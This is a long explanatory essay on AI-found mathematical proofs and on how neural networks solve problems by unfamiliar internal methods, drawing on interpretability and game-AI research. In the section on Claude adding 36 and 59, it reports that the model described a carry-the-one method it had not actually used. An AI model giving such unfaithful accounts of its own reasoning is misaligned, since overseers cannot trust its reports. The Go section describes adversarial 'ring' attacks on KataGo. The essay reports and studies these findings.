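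The agents worked for 88 hours, which cost roughly $6 million to $10 million, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the result but struggled with the 166-page paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who had tested AlphaEvolve with Tao, said the paper was "not written for humans" and didn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

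Haste may explain some of this. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the problem with Alpöge, called OpenAI's paper "terribly written", but said its release had forced him to publish his own AI-assisted results before they were written well. Their later proof, for a fluid with no outside force, followed a route experts had expected. It uses a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, then proves that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao says the general strategy is clear, but the paper still needs more work.

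OpenAI's Lean code doesn't confirm every step in its paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate the problem in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave a chatbot a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a faulty proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the expression equals 1, but this product equals −1. They asked the chatbot to translate the argument into Lean, and it produced a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof showed that the statement was true, but the written argument was still wrong.

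Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. At one point the paper controls a function's derivatives with four further derivatives of another function, while the corresponding Lean code uses five. Elsewhere, the paper and the code reach different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues don't say the paper is wrong, and an extra derivative may matter little in a problem about very smooth functions. But someone reading the paper to learn why the theorem is true can't assume that Lean checked the paper's explanation.

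### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from an easily described set, lie on one line. The zeta function is a formula closely tied to the prime numbers. If the hypothesis is true, the error in a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x grows at most slightly faster than √x. Thousands of published results rely on the assumption that the hypothesis is true.

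Alpöge and Claude produced a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis between 6 October and 16 November 2026. On 20 November Alpöge released it only as Lean code, with a four-page note. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes 175,187 files containing about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Reading the code at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take about eight years. A draft in ordinary prose had passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. He wrote that he hadn't yet mastered large parts of the argument.

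Kevin Buzzard, a leader in computer-checked mathematics, had set out four questions for such proofs a week earlier, as Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts. The answers for this proof were unusually thorough:

- **Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean?** The code used the definition already in Mathlib, Lean's community library, and people read that definition by hand.
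- **Does the code run without errors?** Andrew Sutherland at MIT and other volunteers compiled all of it.
- **Does it prove the stated theorem?** Two comparison programs confirmed that it did, and searches found no gaps or added assumptions.
- **Does it exploit a fault in Lean?** Lean's own checker and four independently written ones accepted it.

By 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities had declared "full confidence" in the proof. Maier notes that a few of the slowest checks were still running the next day, but none had rejected it. The code also proved a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions.

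According to published outlines, the proof's overall plan imitates an older method by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, which worked for a simpler version of the problem. Stepanov used polynomials with many repeated zeros, but these have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The new proof replaces them with a long chain of "theta lifts", which are ways of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of using this chain.

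The proof then finds an upper and a lower limit for the same quantity. The lower limit is a more elaborate version of the fact that a nonzero whole number must be at least 1 in size. Both limits contain the same enormous term, which cancels, so nobody has to calculate it. This leaves a limit on how irregular the primes can be. A longer chain makes this limit tighter, but the errors grow with the square of the chain's length, so the proof has to balance the two.

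People began shortening and explaining the code almost at once. On 25 November, a team at Anthropic released a much shorter version. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) puts this version at about 300,000 lines, but another published count is 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed several AI models to write a 265-page explanation, then produced a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University worked with Claude to produce a 73-page account that lists the steps accepted without checking. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne discuss the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

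These efforts haven't yet produced a full understanding. Soon after the release, Buzzard said, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". But it is too early to call the proof alien, because experts have had only two weeks to study it. The company Axiom has already extended the method to related hypotheses about other number systems, assuming three published theorems. Applying a method to new cases is part of understanding it, but Axiom uses AI extensively, so its success doesn't show how much people have understood.

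### Foreign ideas, or nobody asked for a short version

A proof can be unreadable because it depends on ideas that people lack, or because it uses familiar ideas in a form that nobody tried to make readable. In the second case, ordinary editing should make the proof much easier to follow.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls that in March 2026 Tao expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. As far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics, but it does seem to combine a great many existing areas. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it contained practically all the number theory of the last 50 years.

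Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, tried to measure this breadth in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. He used about 30,000 highly cited papers to divide mathematics into 35 fields, then assigned the steps of five Lean proofs to those fields. Two of the proofs were found with AI and three by people. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others. When one of its steps used another, the two belonged to different fields 29% of the time, which was also the highest share among the five proofs.

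The map is rough. Zador says that he isn't a mathematician and that he generated it automatically. He sorted the steps by the names of files and results, even more roughly for two of the five proofs. A very long proof also has more room for material from other fields. With only two AI-found proofs, the map can't show that machines generally draw on more fields than people do. But it agrees with what number theorists have reported, and it suggests how a proof made of known ideas could still be too hard for its readers to follow, because each part may have experts while nobody is an expert in all of them.

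The shortened version is better evidence that much of the difficulty was avoidable. Even by the larger count, the team removed about 98% of the lines within five days. Alpöge had already predicted that the argument would become much simpler. The hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October had also received little editing, and Torres reports that most came from a single prompt. Researchers simplified the 3SUM and minimum spanning tree proofs before publication, and the results reached other people in a usable form. But those researchers may have picked proofs that were easier to simplify.

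Models can also write acceptable proofs when somebody judges the writing. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao describes a test called First Proof, in which mathematicians supplied ten problems from their research whose solutions they had never put online. The problems were smaller than the Riemann hypothesis. Experts graded four AI systems' answers for correctness and exposition. At least one system earned a passing grade on seven of the ten, meaning its solution needed at most minor revisions.

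Removing unnecessary lines may not be enough, because a proof can also be long for lack of good definitions. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) compares this to repeated code in a program. If a 50-line argument appears 200 times in a proof, writing it out each time takes 10,000 lines. Naming the argument and writing it out once takes 250 lines, 50 for the argument and one for each of the 200 references. The reader also learns a concept that may be useful elsewhere, as chess players do when they learn the word "fork". An AI that has no reason to save space may never name the argument.

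Alpöge similarly sees the difficulty of the proof as a sign that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. If so, the two explanations overlap, because the proof may use only known mathematics and still need new ideas to make it short. The evidence so far suggests that the original was long mainly because it was poorly presented. It is less clear why the shorter version is hard, and the answer will depend on whether experts can find definitions that make it short enough for one person to understand.

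### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that AI hasn't really solved these problems. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can understand, share and use. In the past, nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without understanding its main ideas, so the two usually came together. With AI, people can get a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede think a real solution needs both, and they point out that the Clay Institute says it wants understanding as well as certainty from a Navier–Stokes proof.

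*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* applies the same argument to the later result. It says that a traditional proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without trusting anyone else, because in principle they can check the argument themselves. Anyone who accepts the Riemann proof today has to trust Lean and the people who ran it.

They also accept that an argument can be intelligible and still fail. Another proof of the same hypothesis provided an example on the day Alpöge released his. Alessandro Masullo wrote the 940-page draft without AI and meant it for mathematicians to read. About ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. According to McBurnett, they also showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis it was supposed to prove.

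The opposing view separates establishing a result from explaining it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes proof as the way mathematicians validate discoveries. If machines do more of that technical work, mathematicians can concentrate on the ideas that give it meaning. The essay's example is Niels Abel's proof in the 1820s, which settled that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Mathematicians have largely forgotten the proof itself, but they still use the theory Évariste Galois developed soon afterwards, which explains which equations such formulas can solve.

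Mathematicians argued about this after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases, and some mathematicians and philosophers doubted that it should count. Most came to accept the theorem, though many still wanted a better explanation. But people understood the plan of that proof from the start and left only the cases to the computer, whereas nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the Riemann proof from beginning to end when it appeared.

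Both sides agree that the theorem is true and that people don't yet understand why, so part of the dispute is about what to call the achievement. De Toffoli and Duede's use of "solution" is awkward because the same Lean code could later become part of a real solution just by being explained. They are right that something valuable is missing, but how much that matters depends on why people wanted the proof. Every result that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now has a firmer basis, even if nobody understands the argument.

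The Navier–Stokes result has fewer benefits of this kind. Engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their calculations work, and Tao (2026) wrote a few days before OpenAI's announcement that a solution wouldn't change those calculations much. Mathematicians valued the problem mainly for the new methods they expected to develop while solving it. Tao feared that an AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further progress.

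### From a first proof to the right one

Tao divides the work of solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, persuading other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. He considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. During it, mathematicians often replace the first proof with what he calls the right one, which states the result in its natural generality and connects it to related ideas.

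AI has sped up the first two stages much more than the last two. The Riemann proof passed verification within days but has only begun the third stage. Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can explain, review and absorb them. He thinks a proof that no person can properly explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. He also thinks authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it.

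Better writing from AI would help, but Tao warns that a proof can be too polished. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which show readers where to slow down. A model may make the routine and difficult steps look equally easy. Current models also tend to explain trivial points at length and the new idea only briefly. A reader could get through such a proof quickly and learn little from it.

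Mathematicians, too, have given most of the credit for a theorem to the first person to prove it, and much less to those who later made it understandable. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, proposes that universities and journals give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" about as much credit as they have given to the proof of an open problem.

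## Familiar behaviour, unfamiliar inner workings

Lean code spells out every step of a proof, even if nobody has time to read it. A trained neural network is a large set of numbers, so when it gives the right answer, people can easily assume it used the method they would have. Researchers test this assumption by examining networks' inner workings, or by giving them problems on which different methods would produce different answers.

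### Adding by turning a dial

If it is 7 o'clock now, in 8 hours it will be 3 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this modular addition. Most people would add 7 and 8 to get 15, then subtract 12.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do such sums on a clock with 113 hours. They showed it the answers to 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these answers but failed on the remaining sums. Much later in training, its accuracy on the remaining sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

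The researchers then worked out that the network had learned to treat each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240. These add up to 450 degrees, or one full turn plus 90 degrees, which is the position of 3. The network never has to subtract 12, because a full turn leads back to the same position.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score of

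cos(w(a + b − c))

where a and b are the numbers to add and w is the angle for one hour. The correct answer scores 1. The network gets the angle of the sum from the separate angles with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

With a single dial, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. In the 12-hour example, 3 scores 1 and 2 scores 0.87. Nanda's network therefore adds up the scores from five dials that turn at different speeds. If the example had a second dial that moved 150 degrees an hour, 2 would score −0.87 on it, for a total of 0. The correct answer would total 2, and no other answer would total more than 1.

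When the researchers removed the five corresponding frequencies from the network, it did no better than chance. When they removed all the others instead, it did slightly better than with none removed. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the network depends on these angles. The mathematics is in textbooks, but nobody who saw only the network's answers would have guessed that it was using trigonometry.

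### The clock and the pizza

Similar networks can do the same sums in another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) changed a network's attention, the part of a transformer that controls how it combines information from different inputs. Ordinary attention lets the network multiply signals, as the trigonometric rule requires. When they held attention constant, the network still placed numbers around a dial, but it averaged the two positions instead of adding the angles.

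On a 12-hour dial, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and the point halfway between them lies 225 degrees clockwise from 12. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, but their midpoint is at 45 degrees, in the opposite direction from the centre. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. These lines divide the dial into slices, so the researchers named this method the pizza. They named Nanda's method the clock.

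The pizza has a weakness that the clock lacks. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The score for each answer is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

and the first factor is zero when a and b are opposite each other. A pizza network's score for the correct answer therefore depends on how far apart the two inputs are. Zhong and colleagues turned this into a test that gives 1 if the distance makes no difference. The ordinary network scored 0.85 and the altered one 0.17. The altered network also needed several dials to cover for each other's blind spots. It answered 32.8% of sums correctly with one dial and 91.4% with three.

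Small changes in a network's width or attention could switch it from one method to the other, and some networks used more complicated methods. But networks of the same design may all use the same method. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained with several learning rules and from different random starting points all scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on the same test, which clearly indicates the clock method.

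*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more general method, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each dial narrows down the possible answers, and only one answer fits all the dials. Whether the clock and the pizza count as one method or two depends on how finely you sort methods, as with the ways of multiplying matrices.

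How strange a method looks can also depend on the tools used to study it. Networks that had learned modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a method much harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that they appeared this way because the analysis used a tool suited to addition. The network was turning multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. For example, if only remainders after division by 7 count, 2 is the same as 3² (9) and 6 is the same as 3³ (27). Adding the exponents gives 3⁵ (243), which leaves a remainder of 5, as does 2 × 6 (12). Once the researchers allowed for this step, they could see that the network was using another clock.

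### How Claude added 36 and 59

These small networks were never shown how people do arithmetic, whereas language models are trained on many explanations of it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers described on the Transformer Circuits Thread website which internal features, or recurring patterns of activity, led to Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer when it added 36 and 59.

The model worked along parallel routes. One estimated the answer at about 92. Another worked out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

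When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the sum again in that conversation and found the same parallel routes. In their explanation, the model learned to add and learned to describe addition separately, and its description imitates the ones in its training text.

The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one citation, the model used it to supply 1995 as the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the year changed to 1998, which shows that the feature helps determine the answer.

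Tracing captures only part of what the model does, and the model may do other sums differently. Its way of adding is not very alien, because people also memorise single-digit sums and may check a long calculation by estimating the size of the answer. It is more surprising that the model's clear and plausible explanation described a method it had not used.

### Taxi routes and street maps

A model can also do well at a task without the knowledge that people would need for it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for Manhattan taxi rides, each with a starting point, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "south-east". They trained one model on shortest routes and another on random ones. For new journeys, 97% of the routes the first model produced were the shortest possible.

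Nearly every move the models predicted was legal, meaning that a street led that way. But legality is a weak test of whether a model has learned the map. The researchers give the example of a game like Connect Four with columns 1,000 spaces high. A player who chose columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without knowing anything about the board.

They therefore designed two harder tests. If two rides reach the same corner and have the same destination, a model should allow the same continuations for both. If two rides reach different corners, it should recognise continuations that are possible from only one of them. The researchers also forced the models to make detours. Finally, they drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-wandering model's rides. The map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Real routes with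 random errors added at the same rate gave a much more sensible map.

The researchers concluded that the models' maps were incoherent. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) then looked inside the random-wandering model and found an accurate map. To test whether the model used this map, they changed its internal record of the taxi's location to a different corner next to the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the model's next move was the right one from the new corner, compared with 8% when they changed the record to a random corner.

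Beckmann and colleagues traced the illegal moves to how the model tracks the taxi's position. It stores about 4,500 corners as overlapping patterns of activity. If the pattern for the taxi's true position is weak, the pattern for another corner can dominate, and the model may choose a street that exists only at that other corner. This happened most on long rides that were still far from their destination, which were rare in training. When the researchers strengthened the correct pattern, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on a severe detour test rose from 63.1% to only 71.9%, so position tracking may not be the model's only problem.

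The original conclusion holds up better for the model trained on shortest routes:

| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random wanderings |
|---|---|---|
| Same continuations from the same corner (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Finding continuations that tell two corners apart (1 is perfect) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes when 1% of moves are random detours | 69% | 99% |
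| Valid routes when 75% of moves are random detours | 0% | 74% |
| Corners that Beckmann and colleagues could identify reliably from the model's activity | 12.7% | 99.6% |

The model that was best at finding short routes had the worse map, probably because shortest routes never include a recovery from a wrong turn, so the model had little need to learn the surrounding streets.

### Predicting orbits as Kepler or Newton would

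In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses, which let astronomers predict a planet's position but did not explain why it moved that way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would find Newton's law.

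The researchers trained a model on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary motion, and its predictions were almost perfect. To see what it had learned, they used an "inductive bias probe". They trained the model a little further on small new tasks whose answers depended on the planets' masses, positions and velocities, then examined how it extended the answers to new cases. A model that already relied on those quantities should treat two situations alike if the quantities are alike, but this one often did not.

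The researchers also trained it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law says is proportional to

m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. It found a different and nonsensical formula for each of five sets of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which ignores distance altogether. When the researchers gave a model the true masses and positions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

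Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of this failure to the way the model's coordinates were encoded. The encoding divided each coordinate into 7,000 steps and gave each step an unrelated label, so the model had to learn which steps were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that the model would learn to tolerate its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions the model received.

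When it could see 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an r² of 0.998, but recovered the force less well, at about 0.9. When it could see only two, the result was reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time step t,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × t²

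and the acceleration depends on the force. With 100 positions, the model can fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it, much as Kepler might have done.

These results have the usual limits of probes, and Liu and colleagues also simplified the original task. If the results are right, though, the model used an old human method whose advantage is that fitting a long curve averages out noise. Models given more positions therefore predicted orbits more accurately. The researchers got something like Newton's method only by withholding most of the data.

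### A simple trap for Go programs

In ordinary games, KataGo appears to understand everything a professional Go player does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for exceptions by training a second program to beat it. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

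In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to defend the ring in time and loses all of it. The attacker won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to be stronger than any person, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

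The attacker plays Go so poorly that it loses to amateurs. Strong human players learned its plan and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other programs that are vulnerable to it, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. Amateurs can easily see the danger, so the programs must evaluate the safety of a surrounded group differently from people. Their method gives the same answer in nearly all ordinary games, which is why nobody had noticed the difference.

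People would probably have blind spots too if an opponent could practise against a frozen copy of them millions of times. But a professional who lost this way once would not keep losing to small variations on the same strategy.

The programs did keep losing. KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training, after which it no longer lost to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against this version and two other defences:

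| Defence | Result against a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Practice on positions from the attack (KataGo, May 2024) | Lost 56% of games when searching 65,536 positions per move |
| Nine rounds of training against ever-improving attackers | Lost 81% of games when searching 512 positions per move |
| A transformer in place of KataGo's usual type of network | Still lost to ring attacks |

The defences made the attack harder, especially when the program searched for longer. The attacker in the second row used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into its opponent. Most of the new attacks still used a ring, but changed its shape or the stones inside it in ways that hardly matter to a person. The programs seem to have learned to avoid particular rings without learning the general idea.

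The transformer result suggests that the weakness doesn't come from the usual type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself never faces an opponent who would exploit such a mistake, so its training doesn't correct it.

### Whether stronger systems become more human inside

One view is that better systems will share more of our concepts because those concepts suit the world. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. A balloon contains an enormous number of gas molecules, but you can mostly predict how it will behave from just its temperature, pressure and volume. These summarise everything about the molecules that matters at a distance. Wentworth expects very different minds to settle on the same summaries.

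In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, that as networks improve, their internal representations converge on a shared model of the world, whether they learn from pictures or from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that Huh's team measured whether two networks place the same items close together. For example, a vision network might represent a photograph of a lemon much as it does photographs of limes and oranges. A language model's representations match if they group the captions in the same way.

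Chris Olah, who leads research at Anthropic on the inner workings of networks, conjectures that the ease of understanding models rises and falls as they get stronger. In his view, very simple models are easy to understand, and somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to form the right concepts. Models near human ability have clear concepts that people recognise, but beyond that level the concepts become increasingly alien. Olah and Wentworth could therefore both be right about systems up to human level, and they differ most over systems beyond it.

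There is some evidence that vision networks become more like brains as they improve, and then less like them. Linsley and colleagues found this pattern when they compared networks with monkeys' neurons. Thomas Fel, Linsley and others had found a similar problem in 2022, when they compared 84 networks with records of which parts of a picture people use to recognise an object. The most accurate networks relied on different parts.

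This looks like the last part of Olah's curve, but the decline seems to have begun before the networks overtook people, which is earlier than he would predict. Greater accuracy also doesn't have to bring this decline. When Fel's team trained networks to rely on the same parts of a picture that people do, the networks became both more human-like and more accurate, so the decline may come from training on labelled photographs alone.

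### Newer tests of convergence

The evidence for the Platonic hypothesis has weakened in some respects. Large networks describe each item with so many numbers that two networks can look similar by chance. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and measuring how much similarity remained. After correcting 204 pairs of vision and language models this way, they found little evidence that the overall arrangement of items converges. They did still find convergence in which items are close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that this convergence does not extend to the distances between those neighbours.

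Even agreement about neighbours may have stopped growing. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the match between language and vision models levels off for newer, stronger language models, and that richer captions did not close the gap. For a picture of a car, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be another car seen from the same angle, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make of car.

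Some of the similarity doesn't come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random, untrained weights scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. The trained models resembled each other most in how they processed their input, and on the hard problems they tended to get wrong. They were less alike in the later steps that turn the input into an answer. Those steps matter because, in the taxi models, even an accurate map didn't guarantee good directions.

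The best recent evidence for convergence comes from experiments that change a model's internal activity. For each word, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds the change in a model's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce that word. A single rotation roughly aligns most of these directions in one model with those in another. The researchers took a word's direction from a model trained only on text, rotated it and added it to one region of a picture in a model that handles both pictures and text. The second model then reported a different object in that region. This shows that the two models share something that affects their answers. However, developers often build models that handle pictures and text around a language model, so the two may have been similar to begin with.

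All of these comparisons are between networks trained on material made by people. People chose what to photograph and which details to put in the captions, so the networks could agree because they picked up the same human habits. Such agreement would reflect a human prior and would be weak evidence that every capable mind needs the same concepts.

Systems that learn without human examples are a better test of Wentworth's idea, and their results are mixed. AlphaZero's network contains many human chess concepts along with many patterns that nobody has explained, and whether navigation networks develop grid cells depends heavily on how researchers set them up. If the unexplained share grew as chess programs became stronger, that would fit the last part of Olah's curve. But researchers would first need to rule out the possibility that they were describing the patterns in the wrong way, as happened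 with modular multiplication, where the method looked alien until they found the right description.

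## Whether people can learn what machines find

Finding out whether an unfamiliar strategy is learnable or alien requires trying to teach it to people. Someone who has learned the idea behind a machine's move can use it in positions the machine never showed them, and can teach it to people who have never used the machine. Copying the move isn't enough. Much of the evidence comes from games, because game records predate the machines.

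### An opening move in backgammon

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM trained a neural network called TD-Gammon to play backgammon by having it play against itself. By 1993 it played almost as well as the best human players. Tesauro described the work in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995).

Backgammon players roll dice and race their checkers around a board. If a checker stands alone, the opponent can hit it and send it back to the start. When experts opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, they usually used the 1 to "slot", which means moving a single checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. If the opponent missed it, they could add a second checker on the next turn and hold one of the best points on the board. But the opponent hits it with 15 of the 36 possible rolls, and each hit sets the checker back 20 steps. TD-Gammon rated "splitting" higher, which means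 moving one of the two rearmost checkers a single step. A hit there loses very little progress, because those checkers have hardly left the start.

*TD Gammon* reports that tournament players tried splitting, did well with it, and stopped slotting within a few years. Stronger programs have since rated the two moves about equally for a roll of 2-1, so players may have given up slotting too broadly.

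This was an unusually easy strategy to learn. The rule fits in a sentence, and about one game in five opens with one of these three rolls, always from the same starting position. Players could therefore benefit from the rule without knowing why it worked.

### Seventy years of professional Go

Positions in Go rarely repeat after the opening, so players can't get as far with a fixed rule. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They had KataGo choose its own move in every position and scored the professional's move as

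100 − (W_K − W_P)

where W_K is the chance of winning, in per cent, that KataGo estimated for its own choice, and W_P is its estimate for the professional's move. If KataGo's move would win 52% of the time and the professional's 49%, the professional scores 97.

A game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move at which it departed from every earlier game in the records. A game that first departed at move 10 scored 50.

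The quality of human players' Go moves changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. The novelty of their moves had been falling, because the more games have been played, the harder it is to play something new early in a game. Novelty also jumped after AlphaGo.

The researchers then compared the move that made each game new with the other moves, allowing for who played it and how early it came. Before AlphaGo, these novel moves were about 0.61 points worse than the others. Afterwards, the other moves improved by about 0.60 points and the novel ones by about 1.11, which reduced the gap to 0.09. Novel moves were still no better than the others on average, but professionals now lost very little by playing them.

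A comparison of play before and after AlphaGo can't show that programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes two studies that provide stronger evidence. In one, Choi and colleagues found that professionals began to improve in 2017, after the release of a free program, and gained about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained more than older ones. The other study found that Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

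Anyone could study AlphaGo's 2016 games against Lee Sedol, but professionals improved only later. This suggests that watching a superhuman program play helped them less than being able to use one to analyze their own positions. Go programs have since become ubiquitous in serious study, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*.

### Memorised moves or understood ideas

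Professionals might have improved just by memorising what the programs played. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers left these out, the remaining moves still improved.
- By move 21, 99% of games had departed from all earlier ones, so players could hardly have memorised the best reply. Moves 21 to 50 improved anyway.
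- Players also improved at replying when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred sequence.
- The researchers added 600,000 moves by a program to the records, as if it had played them just before AlphaGo's victory. A professional who copied one of those openings would no longer count as playing something new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests make it unlikely that players were only reciting whole openings, but they are less good at ruling out memorised fragments. A player can memorise a corner sequence and use it even when the whole-board position is new. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may still be its second choice or another program's first choice. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that people's moves have matched those of such programs much more often since 2017, and suggests that people copy machine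 solutions and then keep them.

Go professionals probably learned something between a list of moves and a theory. They can recognise the kinds of position that suit a new idea without being able to define them, much as they now find Move 37 natural but struggle to explain when it works.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Game records show how well people played but not which ideas they had learned. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted particular ideas from the program and tried to teach them to the four grandmasters mentioned earlier.

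They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by only 75 rating points, so the disagreements were likely to involve ideas that the program had learned late in training. In each position, AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play and rejects others. The researchers recorded the network's activity along these lines and looked for a list of weights v, not all zero, such that

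v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the activity on the preferred line and z⁻ is the activity on a rejected one. The dot means multiplying each number in the activity by its weight and adding up the results. The weighted sum then measures something that the preferred line has more of. If AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. They favoured lists in which most weights were zero, to leave out irrelevant activity. A probe starts from a concept that people have already named, but this method needs no names.

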